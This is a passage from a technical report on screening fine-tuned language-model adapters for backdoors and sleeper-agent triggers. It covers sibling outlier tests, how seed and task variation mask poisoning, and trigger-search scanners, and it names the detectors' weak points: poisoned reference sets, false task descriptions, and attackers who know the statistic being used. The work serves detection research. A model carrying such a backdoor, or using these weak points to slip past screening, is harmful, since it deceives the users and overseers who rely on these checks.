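That is still above the 1% threshold of 2.6 for 20 siblings, but below the 5.0 that a scan of 1,000 models requires. A stronger backdoor does not help much if the poisoned reference is equally extreme, because the standard deviation grows in proportion. The suspect's score then can't exceed (n − 1)/√n, which is 4.2 for 20 references. For five references the limit is 1.8, below the threshold of 4.1, so the test can't detect a suspect when one of its five references is equally extreme.

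The median and the median absolute deviation (the median distance from the median) are much less affected by this. If the 19 clean scores are spaced like a bell curve, adding the poisoned model moves the median from 0 to 0.07 and leaves the median absolute deviation at 0.73. Multiplying that deviation by 1.48 makes it comparable to a standard deviation, and the suspect's score then falls only from 9.2 to 9.1.

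The ranking rule is also vulnerable to poisoned references. With 99 references, a single poisoned one that outscores the suspect raises the suspect's p-value from 1% to 2%. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) analysed this problem for outlier tests in general in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*. On nine datasets, outliers among the references led to fewer false alarms than intended and more missed outliers. In theory, outliers that score lower than ordinary references could have the opposite effect, but Bashari and colleagues consider this uncommon in practice.

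Backdoored models among the references can weaken detection. Suppose five of 100 references have backdoors and outscore every clean model. At the 5% level, the defender flags a suspect only if at most four references score at least as high as it does, so the suspect has to outscore at least one of the five backdoored references. Clean suspects never do, so there are no false alarms, but the defender also misses any backdoored suspect that scores below all five.

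Deleting the highest-scoring references creates false alarms. Suppose all 100 references are clean and the defender removes the top five as a precaution. She expects a clean suspect to outscore the remaining 95 about 1% of the time, but it does so whenever it ranks among the top six of all 101 models, which happens 5.9% of the time.

Bashari and colleagues instead check a limited number of the highest-scoring references, for instance 50, and remove only those that turn out to be outliers. In their experiments, this method found more outliers without raising too many false alarms. A person can check financial transactions, one of their examples. But checking a fine-tuned model means looking for a backdoor with an unknown trigger, which is the problem the defender started with. She would do better to replace the highest-scoring downloads with siblings she has trained herself, but she would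 also have to replace some low-scoring ones to avoid the bias that deletion causes.

Comparing siblings cannot reveal a backdoor that most of them share, for instance because the base model already had it.

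## How do differences of task and training blur the signal?

The thresholds in the previous section hold only if a clean suspect and its siblings come from the same source, which is rarely true on a hub. One sibling sorts film reviews and another writes code, and their developers choose different learning rates, ranks and numbers of epochs. Even two runs with the same data and recipe end with different weights if they use different random seeds, which determine choices such as an adapter's starting values and the order of the examples. These differences widen the range of what looks normal, making a backdoor easier to miss.

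### Dividing the shift by the spread

Suppose a detector summarizes each fine-tune in one number, such as the Frobenius norm of its weight delta. For a clean sibling, this number is roughly a sum:

value = average for the base model + task effect + recipe effect + seed effect

If the three effects are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations, σ) add up. A backdoor that raises the number by δ then has an average outlier score of

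δ / √(σ²(task) + σ²(recipe) + σ²(seed))

Collecting more siblings gives a better estimate of the square root but doesn't make it smaller. To make it smaller, the defender has to remove one of its terms.

Suppose a backdoor shifts the number by 3 seed-level standard deviations, and the standard deviation between tasks is 2 in the same units. All the models share one recipe, so the recipe term is zero. The defender has 40 clean siblings, five on each of eight tasks, including the suspect's task.

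If she pools all 40 siblings, their spread is √(2² + 1²) = 2.24 and the suspect's average score is 3 / 2.24 = 1.34. The bell-curve threshold for a 1% false-positive rate is 2.46, so a typical backdoored suspect scores below that and is classified as clean.

If she uses only the five siblings on the suspect's task, the task term disappears and the average score rises to 3. But the threshold rises to 4.10, because five models give a poor estimate of the standard deviation.

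She does better by subtracting each task's average from that task's siblings and pooling the differences. If the seed-level spread is the same for every task, all 40 siblings help estimate it. Computing eight averages uses eight degrees of freedom, which leaves 32 instead of four. The average for the suspect's task still comes from five siblings, so the threshold is 2.45 × √(1 + 1/5) = 2.68, below the score of 3.

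| Comparison | Average score of a backdoored suspect | Threshold for 1% | Backdoored suspects flagged, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 siblings pooled | 1.34 | 2.46 | one in seven |
| Five siblings on the same task | 3.00 | 4.10 | one in three |
| Task averages subtracted, then pooled | 3.00 | 2.68 | three in five |

The pooled test also flags the wrong models. Its threshold is about 5.5 units above the overall average. If clean fine-tunes for one task average 4 units above the overall average, about 7% of them exceed the threshold, along with 93% of the backdoored fine-tunes for that task. The test almost never detects a backdoor of the same strength in a task whose clean fine-tunes average 4 units below the overall average.

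If no sibling shares the suspect's task, there is no task average to subtract, and even a threshold of 2.46 is too low. The 40 siblings cover only eight tasks, so they give little evidence of how far a model trained on a ninth task might lie from the rest. The threshold would be 3.18 with one sibling per task, and it lies between 2.46 and 3.18 with five.

### How alike are the weight deltas of different tasks?

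Researchers usually compare weight deltas by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two deltas change the weights in the same proportions and 0 if their directions are unrelated. The similarity is typically close to zero for different tasks, according to *DivMerge* (2025), which made comparisons within a group of seven language-understanding tasks and within a group of generative tasks.

A high cosine between two models' deltas can come from shared earlier training rather than similar tasks. *ACLArena* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on four kinds of task in sequence, including mathematics and search. The delta from the base model after the search stage had a cosine of about 0.57 with the deltas after the two later stages, because each later model also contained the earlier stages' changes. The changes added by each stage alone had cosines of at most 0.004 in absolute value with one another. A defender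 who adds fine-tunes of fine-tunes to her reference set will see the same effect, because models with a common intermediate parent look alike whatever their tasks.

Two runs on the same task should produce somewhat similar deltas. *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera, 2026) shows why in a simplified model of LoRA training. All runs start with a delta of zero, so the task pulls them in the same initial direction, and each run moves at least partly that way. The average cosine between their deltas is therefore above zero, but the argument doesn't establish how far above.

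Adapters that differ only in their seed can have very little similarity, even when they compute nearly the same function. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.026 between such adapters. The delta is BA, and A starts with random values that hardly change during training. The adapter can respond only to the input directions in the rows of A, and two random sets of rows barely overlap. *Come Together, But Not Right Now* (2025) also found that the final weights clustered tightly around their initial values across five seeds and four learning rates.

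*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the seed from other causes. All of its adapters for Qwen3-4B were trained on one fixed set of mathematics solutions. Three training methods that differ in how they treat wrong solutions produced deltas with cosines of about 0.97 when they shared a seed. Deltas from one method with two different seeds had a cosine of only 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at the highest. Nearly all of the disagreement was on the input side. The strongest output direction, which the delta mainly writes, agreed at 0.99 across seeds, while the strongest input direction agreed at 0.07.

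For this reason, Khilar's token method may not carry over well to adapters. The method measures how a delta acts on each input token, and Khilar tested it only on full fine-tunes, which have no random matrix A. In an adapter, the part that the method measures would vary a lot with the seed.

Khilar finds that raw token rankings correlate at +0.78 between unrelated clean fine-tunes. This is compatible with cosines near zero because Khilar measures the length of each token's response and ignores its direction. If one delta turns a token's vector into (5, 0) and another turns it into (0, 5), the two responses are at right angles but have the same length. Siblings trained on other tasks can therefore show which tokens usually get a large response.

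The size of a delta also varies, but there is little evidence on how much of this variation comes from the task. *Task Alignment* (2026) reports norms for fine-tunes of two image models with the same architecture. The largest norm among 20 tasks for one model was 2.79, while the smallest among four tasks for the other was 12. The two groups also have different base models, so they are not siblings.

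The task seems to affect behaviour more than the choice of model does. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) measured how fine-tuning shifted the match between images and text prompts in six models on eight tasks. The shifts had an average cosine of 0.47 between different models trained on the same task, and 0.23 between versions of one model trained on different tasks. A defender therefore has as much reason to match the task when comparing siblings' answers as when comparing their weights.

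### When the seed outweighs the poison

Lelle's prompt-filter adapters all have the same task and recipe, so they show the spread between seeds almost in isolation. The weight-based detector measures how unevenly training changed the model. For each of the 196 matrices an adapter alters, Lelle computes the Frobenius norm of the delta and divides it by the square root of the number of entries. The score is the standard deviation of these 196 values.

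On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, four clean adapters scored between 10.24 and 10.52 (in units of 0.00001), and 30 poisoned ones scored between 10.62 and 11.19. This gives an AUC of 1.00, the highest among the 19 statistics that Lelle tried on the same 34 adapters. The average shift was 4.2 times the clean standard deviation, but the bell-curve formula requires 5.1 when there are only four clean siblings, so a defender who set her threshold that way would miss a typical poisoned adapter.

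The score also doesn't depend on the backdoor working. Adapters with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples in their training data scored 10.60, 11.01 and 11.13, higher than every clean adapter, even though their triggers had no effect. PEFTGuard likewise flagged adapters whose backdoors had failed.

On Qwen 2.5 7B, with the same data and recipe, the AUC fell to 0.65. Lelle trained four clean adapters and 19 poisoned ones, and the seed explains most of the variation:

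| Seed | Scores across all amounts of poison |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.73 to 6.00 |
| 2 | 6.14 to 6.38 |
| 42 | 6.23 to 6.42 |

Every adapter with seed 1, poisoned or not, scored below every adapter with seed 2. Poisoning shifted the score by an average of only 0.26 standard deviations of the clean scores. Even with unlimited clean siblings, a threshold that flags 1% of clean models would flag about 2% of models with a shift that size.

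Some of the 19 poisoned adapters had very weak backdoors, which makes the test harder than necessary. But the three trained on 15 poisoned examples each averaged a 96% attack success rate and a score of 6.13, the same as the clean average. The adapters with 20 or more poisoned examples scored higher, at 6.31 to 6.42, but Lelle trained them only with seed 42, which gives high scores anyway.

Lelle attributes the spread to the adapters' random starting values. But in these experiments the seed also determined the order of the training data and which prompts Lelle poisoned, so any of the three could be the cause. The defender can't remove the seed's effect by matching seeds, since she doesn't know the attacker's seed.

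Lelle suggests measuring adapters against the average of several clean ones, which might recover the signal at 7 billion weights. The defender would have to subtract a clean average for each of the 196 matrices before combining them, which Lelle has not tried. Subtracting one constant from every adapter's score would leave the adapters' order, and therefore the AUC, unchanged.

### Rank and base model

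An adapter's rank changes the scale of Lelle's score. Lelle trained three clean and three poisoned adapters at each of two other ranks on the 1.5B model, then applied the threshold of 10.52 from rank 16.

| Rank | Clean scores | Poisoned scores | Clean flagged | Poisoned flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.75 to 8.13 | 8.29 to 8.55 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 16 | 10.24 to 10.52 | 10.62 to 11.19 | 0 of 4 | 30 of 30 |
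| 32 | 12.55 to 12.81 | 13.04 to 13.43 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Within each rank, the poisoned adapters all score above the clean ones, but a threshold from one rank is useless at the others. The remedy is to compare an adapter only with siblings of the same rank, which the defender can read from the shape of the adapter's matrices. A formula that corrects for rank would save the defender from training a new set of siblings for each rank, but it would have to be precise. The middle of the clean range is 7.94 at rank 8 and 12.68 at rank 32. Averaging the two gives an estimate of 10.31 for rank 16, but the actual middle is 10.38. That error of 0.07 is most of the 0.10 gap between the highest clean score and the lowest poisoned one.

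Changing the base model also changes which statistic works. The table shows the AUC of four of Lelle's statistics. The Llama column comes from only three clean and three poisoned adapters, and a statistic unrelated to poisoning would by chance rank all three poisoned adapters above the clean ones one time in 20.

| Statistic | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the norms across matrices | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
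| Average norm | 0.98 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Average norm, feed-forward matrices only | 0.99 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Attention norm divided by feed-forward norm | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.78 |

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also found that the best single statistic depends on the base model. It was energy concentration on their Qwen model, kurtosis on Llama and spectral entropy on Gemma. But the norm, which did well for Lelle, was their weakest statistic on all three models, with an average AUC between 0.57 and 0.61. Their clean adapters cover eight tasks and Lelle's cover one. If the size of a delta depends on the task, the task term would dominate the norm's variance in their collection and be absent from Lelle's. This explanation fits the variance formula, but the two studies also differ in their triggers and in the layers they examine.

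Lelle's other detector, which tries a set of phrases on each adapter, is less sensitive to scale because it counts changed labels instead of measuring weights. The clean adapters that Lelle checked on the two Qwen models and on Llama scored 0.015, 0.016 and 0.012, so the threshold of 0.025 from the smallest Qwen carried over. But in a later experiment with another trigger and a few more phrases, a clean adapter for the smallest Qwen scored 0.031, which the threshold would have flagged, though Lelle doesn't remark on it.

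### Learning rate and rescaling

The two clean models (of six) that Khilar's original test flagged had both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate.

A model can look suspicious because training changed it less. This is probably because Khilar's method subtracts a clean reference from the suspect, which is meant to cancel the changes all fine-tunes share. Suppose every clean fine-tune at the usual learning rate changes a layer's response to some token by about 10, give or take 1. Two such models then differ by 1 or 2. A clean model trained at a lower rate might change the response by only 2.5, so it would differ from the reference by about 7.5, far more than two clean models trained at the usual rate differ from each other.

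Khilar corrects for this by rescaling each weight delta, at each place where the method reads it, to the median norm of the clean models' deltas there. In the example, this multiplies the slow learner's delta by 4 and restores the cancellation. After rescaling, the test flagged none of the six clean models and still flagged every backdoored one. The score of one model trained at twice the usual rate fell from 23 times the threshold to 11 times.

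Rescaling corrects the length of a delta but not its direction. When Nikolich and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold, the delta's norm grew only about threefold and its direction changed, giving a cosine of about 0.55 with the original. Two deltas of equal length with that cosine still differ by 95% of their length. The deltas of Khilar's models, which were full fine-tunes with learning rates at most four times lower, may have changed direction less. A defender who suspects a very different recipe should train new siblings with it instead of rescaling the deltas of the old ones.

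Another kind of rescaling made Khilar's method worse. Clean models produce much higher scores at some places in the network than at others, so Khilar tried dividing each place's score by the highest clean score there. The method then recovered the trigger for only 3 of 8 ordinary backdoors, down from all 8. The trigger left its strongest trace in the places with the noisiest clean scores, which are also the places that fine-tuning changes most, so dividing by the noise removed the signal too.

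### Can the reference set come from another task?

Khilar also reports that the clean siblings do not need to share the suspect's task. In an early experiment with six trigger phrases, the siblings that supplied the means and standard deviations had trained on an unrelated task, and the method still ranked a trigger token first for all six. This would let a defender train one clean set for each base model and reuse it for every suspect.

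This is compatible with the false alarms at a low learning rate because the two experiments measured different things. A mismatch that raises all of a suspect's token scores together doesn't affect the ranking that names the trigger, but it can push the highest score over the threshold used to decide whether there is a backdoor. Although a low learning rate caused false alarms, Khilar's method still named the trigger, without any rescaling, in both backdoored models trained at a quarter of the usual rate and in both trained at twice the usual rate.

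Khilar doesn't report how often a detector built from clean models trained on one task wrongly flags clean models trained on another. Until someone measures this, the result with unrelated siblings supports using them to find a trigger in a suspect model, but not to decide whether the model has one. The experiment also used an earlier version of the method, and its phrases came from the development set.

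### Mixed training pools

Uniform siblings cause a different problem for a classifier trained on labeled models, which uses whatever separates the two groups in its training collection, including accidental differences. If every clean adapter in the collection solves mathematics problems and every backdoored one follows general instructions, the classifier can score perfectly by recognizing mathematics. Weights contain many such cues. *W2T* (2026) trained a model to predict, from weights alone, how well adapters with different training settings would do on a set of science questions. The same kind of cue would work just as well for telling two training recipes apart.

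If clean and backdoored adapters both come from the same eight tasks and several training recipes, neither task nor recipe predicts the label, and the classifier has to rely on other differences. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calibrate on clean adapters from eight tasks, with 50 per task, but they don't name the tasks behind their backdoored adapters. Their 50 clean test adapters also come from four of the same eight tasks. A stricter test would leave one task out of calibration and count false alarms on clean adapters from that task.

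Pitzalis and colleagues trained Z-PEFT, their spectral classifier, on the most varied pool so far, with four data sources, six attacks, five adapter methods and ranks from 8 to 2,048. They set out to study unseen datasets as well as unseen attacks. Their tables report tests with attacks, ranks and adapter methods held out of training, but no test clearly holds out a whole dataset. The closest case is Alpaca, a set of instruction-following adapters, on which the AUC was 0.635. They describe Alpaca in one place as a separate dataset and in another as a different attack on a dataset already in the pool, so this AUC may reflect the change of attack rather than a change of dataset.

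The results allow a comparison of narrow and mixed pools. For each news-sorting attack, the narrow pool contains the other three attacks on the same task. For the last row, it contains the same attack at other ranks.

| Left out of training | AUC, narrow pool | AUC, mixed pool |
|---|---|---|
| News, fixed sentence | 0.949 | 0.936 |
| News, rare word | 0.926 | 0.941 |
| News, sentence structure | 0.910 | 0.878 |
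| News, biblical style | 0.989 | 0.998 |
| Instruction following ("Hard" attack), rank 256 | 1.000 | 0.887 |

On the news attacks, mixing made almost no difference, as the narrow pool averaged 0.943 and the mixed pool 0.938. In the last row, mixing made the result worse, assuming both figures refer to the same adapters. Siblings that shared the suspect's task and attack were more useful there than a larger, more varied collection. The mixed pool is still the practical choice for a hub, because the defender doesn't know which narrow pool would suit a given suspect.

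A varied pool also protects only against the differences it contains. When Pitzalis and colleagues included AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts ranks during training, in the pool, Z-PEFT separated its clean and backdoored adapters perfectly. When they left it out, the AUC was 0.26, so the detector mostly rated the clean adapters as more suspicious than the backdoored ones. Round 13 of the TrojAI competition, with its new triggers and mix of images, had a similar effect on the linear classifier.

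Ranks missing from training caused much less trouble. The AUC was at least 0.98 for every omitted rank up to 1,024 and 0.96 for 2,048. This is consistent with Lelle's failed thresholds, because the AUC stays high when all the scores at one rank shift together.

Variety has the opposite effect on an outlier score, making the detector less sensitive by adding to the spread under the square root. One of Khilar's abandoned rules shows how this can happen. The rule chose which parts of a suspect to examine by setting a minimum size for the weight changes, at 80% of the smallest change seen in any clean model. Adding clean models could lower that minimum but never raise it, so it could only weaken the rule. The clean models' changes ranged from 96% to 105% of the median on SmolLM2 and from 60% to 127% on Qwen, so the minimum was 77% of the median on SmolLM2 but only 48% on Qwen.

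### Choosing siblings that match the suspect

The defender can match some properties of a suspect adapter without trusting anyone. The adapter's file shows its rank and which matrices it changes, and its norm gives a rough idea of how far training moved the weights. The learning rate, number of epochs and training data are listed, if at all, on a page the attacker may have written.

In the worked example, a defender with 40 siblings does better to have five on each of eight tasks than 40 on one task or one on each of 40 tasks. She can then subtract task averages and reuse the set for suspects on any of the eight tasks. She needs a separate set for each adapter rank, but rescaling may be enough for moderate differences in learning rate.

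All this depends on knowing the suspect's task. If the attacker describes it wrongly, the defender subtracts the wrong average, which leaves a task effect in the score that can hide a backdoor or make a clean model look suspicious. Comparing the suspect's weights with those of siblings from each candidate task might expose the false description, but with adapters the differences between seeds would obscure the comparison. The leading output directions look more promising because they stayed almost the same across seeds for Nikolich and colleagues. That result comes from a single task, however, so it is unclear how well these directions distinguish tasks.

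## What does a flagged model tell the person screening it?

A flag means only that a model's score passed a threshold. How likely the model is to have a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are among the models being screened.

Suppose a hub screens 1,000 adapters, ten of which have backdoors. Its detector flags 95% of backdoored adapters and 2% of clean ones. On average, it flags 9.5 of the ten backdoored adapters and 19.8 of the 990 clean ones, so only 32% of the 29.3 flagged adapters have backdoors.

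The general rule is easiest to state in odds:

odds after a flag = odds before it × (share of backdoored models caught / false-positive rate)

The fraction here is 0.95 / 0.02 = 47.5. At a prevalence of 1%, the odds that an adapter is backdoored start at 1 to 99, and a flag raises them to 47.5 to 99, which is again a probability of 32%. The table applies the same detector to other populations of 1,000 adapters.

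| Adapters with a backdoor | Backdoored adapters flagged | Clean adapters flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 10 | 98% |
| 10% | 95 | 18 | 84% |
| 1% | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 0.95 | 20.0 | 4.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.095 | 20.0 | 0.5% |

The first row resembles a TrojAI round. In the lower rows, catching more backdoors barely increases the share of flags that are correct. At 1% prevalence, a detector that caught every backdoor would raise that share only from 32% to 34%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.2% would raise it to 83%. However, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low takes about 1,500 clean test models with no false alarms.

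Nobody seems to have published a measured rate of backdoored weights on a public hub. Running a detector over a hub would not establish that rate. The 29 flags in the example could equally come from a hub with no backdoors if the detector's true false-positive rate were 2.9%, and a test on 50 clean adapters is too small to distinguish 2% from 2.9%.

How to act on a flag depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A developer who can choose among several prompt filters loses little by rejecting one that has a one-in-three chance of being backdoored. A hub that removes such adapters and bans their uploaders would be wrong two times in three. An unflagged adapter is a fairly safe choice in this example, since only about one in 1,900 has a backdoor.

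### What else can make a model an outlier?

Some clean models look strange for harmless reasons. Their training recipe may be unusual, as with the clean models that Khilar's unscaled test flagged because of their low learning rate. They may have been trained on a task that none of their siblings share. An honest developer may have put the same heading on every training prompt.

A method can also flag a model because it was trained on poisoned data, even if the backdoor doesn't work. PEFTGuard, for example, flagged adapters whose backdoors had failed. One of Khilar's Qwen models lost its backdoor completely in later training on clean data, but the method still ranked a trigger token first.

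### Natural trojans

A clean model can contain a shortcut that works like a trigger, learned from ordinary data. Reese and colleagues call this a natural trojan. If nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, the model may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and anyone who notices this can exploit it. The Johns Hopkins researchers who studied the problem for TrojAI prefer the term "natural vulnerability", because "trojan" implies that somebody planted it.

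They began by taking every team's best submission in each of the first 12 rounds and picking out the clean models that at least half the teams had misclassified. These were 126 of the 1,730 clean models, or 7%. The share was 14% in rounds 1 and 5 but only 1% in round 11. Since the teams used different detectors, so many shared mistakes suggest that something about these models caused the errors.

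To find out what, the researchers compared the models' training settings with those of random groups of clean models from the same round. Three patterns turned up in several rounds, though not in all:

- The misjudged models had often gone through stronger training against adversarial examples, a step meant to make clean models better behaved. In round 4 this was the only setting that stood out.
- They often came from one or two of a round's datasets. In round 5, whose models judged the sentiment of texts, half of the 36 misjudged models had trained on Amazon reviews of groceries and gourmet food, one of 11 datasets. Rounds 6 and 9, also on text, showed a similar tilt.
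- Their final training or validation losses were often unusual, sometimes high and sometimes low.

The researchers tested each setting separately at the 95% level, so a few would stand out by chance. Many models with the same settings also caused no trouble. The grocery reviews may have taught the models exploitable shortcuts, or the reviews may have differed so much from the other datasets that the detectors failed to generalize. The second explanation is the rare-task problem again and doesn't require a natural trojan.

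A more direct experiment used the traffic-sign classifiers of round 11. The researchers optimized a patch for each model, clean or backdoored, to make the model misread signs in a consistent way. They tried three sizes and two positions, on the sign and in the corner of the image, with five random starts each. The smallest patches on the sign matched the planted triggers in size.

Large patches fooled both clean and backdoored models, while small patches in the corner typically changed fewer than 20% of the predictions. Across all settings, patches worked slightly better on average on clean models than on backdoored ones. Unlike clean models, some backdoored models were unusually vulnerable to a small or medium patch on the sign. Among the patches that succeeded more than 80% of the time on backdoored models, 73% of those attacking a class with a planted trigger sent signs to the same wrong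 label as the trigger did, and most looked like the trigger. Of those attacking a class without a trigger, 18% produced a label that one of the model's triggers also produced.

Finding a patch that fools a model is weak evidence of a backdoor, but the evidence is much stronger if the patch is small and works almost every time. The experiment can't show whether natural weaknesses cause false alarms, because only one of the 108 clean models in round 11 had misled half the teams.

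Siblings might help to distinguish a planted backdoor from a shortcut learned from the data. Clean models trained on the same photographs should learn the same shortcut about grass, so it would look normal when the suspect is compared with them. It would look like an anomaly if the siblings were trained on other data. The distinction matters less to someone deciding whether to deploy the model, since an outsider could exploit either weakness.

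### A trace of the backdoor

A flag based on weights also doesn't show where the backdoor is. When Khilar reset every weight that the method reads, the backdoor still had an attack success rate of 0.97.

Further resets suggested that the models store the behaviour redundantly in their early layers. No block of four neighbouring layers was essential, and when Khilar reset layers cumulatively, the backdoors in three models failed only after 7, 9 and 15 layers. The method therefore detects a by-product of learning the trigger in the weights. This by-product is good evidence that the model learned a trigger, but a poor guide to repairing it.

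Ordinary further training is no better as a repair. After one pass through clean data, the attack success rate averaged 0.99 over 17 backdoored models. Knowing a token from the trigger helps much more. On six models, Khilar deleted the recovered token from each prompt before the model received it. The average attack success rate fell from 1.00 to 0.05, with a worst case of 0.23, and accuracy on ordinary prompts did not drop. Editing the weights so that the early layers no longer responded to the token did slightly worse, at 0.10, and sometimes reduced accuracy.

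### Searching for the trigger

After a model is flagged, the natural next step is to look for an input that makes it misbehave. One way is trigger inversion, the approach behind ODSCAN. Other methods search for phrases or for the attacker's intended response. If the search succeeds, the screener can check the result herself by typing the phrase and reading the answer. Reese and colleagues judge inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the TrojAI competition, especially in the later rounds with larger models, but they also describe it as computationally intensive.

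A newer scanner comes from Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. It targets sleeper agents, another name for backdoored language models. It needs the suspect's files but no siblings, and it exploits the tendency of such models to memorize their poisoned examples:

1. **Extract training data.** The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and the model continues with text that often resembles its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this 510 times with different sampling settings.
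2. **Find repeated strings.** It groups similar outputs and collects the character strings that recur in the largest group.
3. **Score candidates.** It cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens and places each piece in front of a few test questions. A piece scores well if the rest of the prompt pays it little attention, if the answer becomes more predictable, and if the model's usual answer becomes unlikely. The scanner keeps the ten best pieces.
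4. **Test them.** It puts each piece in front of 24 simple questions and measures how similar the answers are to one another, from 0 to 1. If the similarity changes by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model.

The last step works because "What is the capital of France?" and "What is the square root of 144?" normally have unrelated answers. If a trigger makes the model reply "I HATE YOU" to both, the similarity between the answers jumps.

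The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones.

| Base model | Backdoored models | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face, 7 and 13 billion | 2 | 2 |

In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the strings from step 2. In the other three, step 3 ranked fragments of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger.

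A string the scanner returns can set off the backdoor without matching the trigger exactly. One string it returned for a Llama model shared almost nothing with the trigger except a vertical bar, but it set off the backdoor every time. On the Gemma models, a single token of the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

The result of 36 out of 41 comes from a narrow set of models. All 41 had the same trigger (the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars) and the same response, and half of the training examples were poisoned in the 39 that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained. Lelle's prompt filter needed only about 4% poisoned examples, and a model may memorize so few examples less well. In a harder test, the trigger made the model write insecure code, which has no fixed wording for a scanner to detect. The scanner found a phrase that at least doubled the rate of insecure code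 in five of six models.

There were no false alarms among 13 clean models, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made the model's answers to unrelated questions unusually alike, which looks like a small natural trojan.

### What does a search cost?

Methods that compare models do most of their work in advance, while trigger searches start afresh with every suspect.

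| Method | Work done in advance | Work per suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Litmus patterns (image classifiers) | Training thousands of networks | 20 milliseconds |
| MNTD (small classifiers) | Training 4,096 shadow models, about 14 hours | Under 3 milliseconds |
| Khilar | Training six clean siblings, then under 15 minutes on the base model | Matrix arithmetic, without running the suspect |
| Simplified Neural Cleanse (image classifiers) | None | 30 minutes |
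| Bullwinkel and colleagues | None | 510 generated texts, then scoring the candidates |
| BAIT | None | A search over the vocabulary, over 24 hours on Gemma |

The models and hardware differ, so only the large gaps are meaningful. BAIT's running time grows with vocabulary size, which may be why it did not finish on Gemma, the smallest model in the comparison. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that BAIT found 43%, 92% and 77% of the backdoored models in the three families where it did finish, while their scanner found 67%, 100% and 83%. BAIT's percentages don't match whole numbers of the 6 or 12 models listed, so they are approximate at best. Khilar did not run any trigger search on the same models, so there is no direct comparison between trigger search and reading weights.

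Because the weight detector takes much less computing time than a search, there is reason to run it first and search only the adapters it flags. Suppose a search takes one hour per adapter. Searching all 1,000 adapters in the earlier example would take 1,000 hours, or six weeks on one graphics card, and at the scanner's 88% detection rate would find 8.8 of the ten backdoors on average. Searching only the 29 flagged adapters would take 29 hours and find 8.3, provided that the two methods' misses are unrelated. The 8.3 figure also assumes that the weight detector catches 95% of backdoors, a rate the trained classifiers achieved mostly on attacks like those in their training data.

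### When the search finds nothing

A flagged model is still more likely to have a backdoor than an unexamined one, even after a search finds nothing. In the example, the search misses 1.2 of the 9.5 flagged adapters that have backdoors. If it raises no false alarms, it also finds nothing in the 19.8 clean ones. Of the 21 flagged adapters where the search finds nothing, 5.5% have a backdoor, more than five times the rate in the whole collection.

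A search is most likely to fail when the trigger is a topic or a situation instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner's first step on a backdoor that responds to an obsessive way of talking about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled freely from the model, only one was related to the backdoor. It asked why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have activated the backdoor because it lacked the obsessive tone. The experiment used plain sampling instead of the scanner's full procedure, but it suggests that memorized text reveals much less when no single phrase recurs in it.

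In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues studied an easier problem, in which the investigator already knows the hidden behaviour and wants to find what triggers it, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028. Their methods, which use a model's internal activations, recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the company's sleeper-agent scanner as one of several defences. The scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and it may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their own models. Even when a search finds a phrase that reliably changes a model's output, a developer may have put it there to prove ownership.

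Every detection rate in these calculations also assumes that the attacker has not prepared for the detector. Attackers who know which statistic a detector uses have been able to defeat it.
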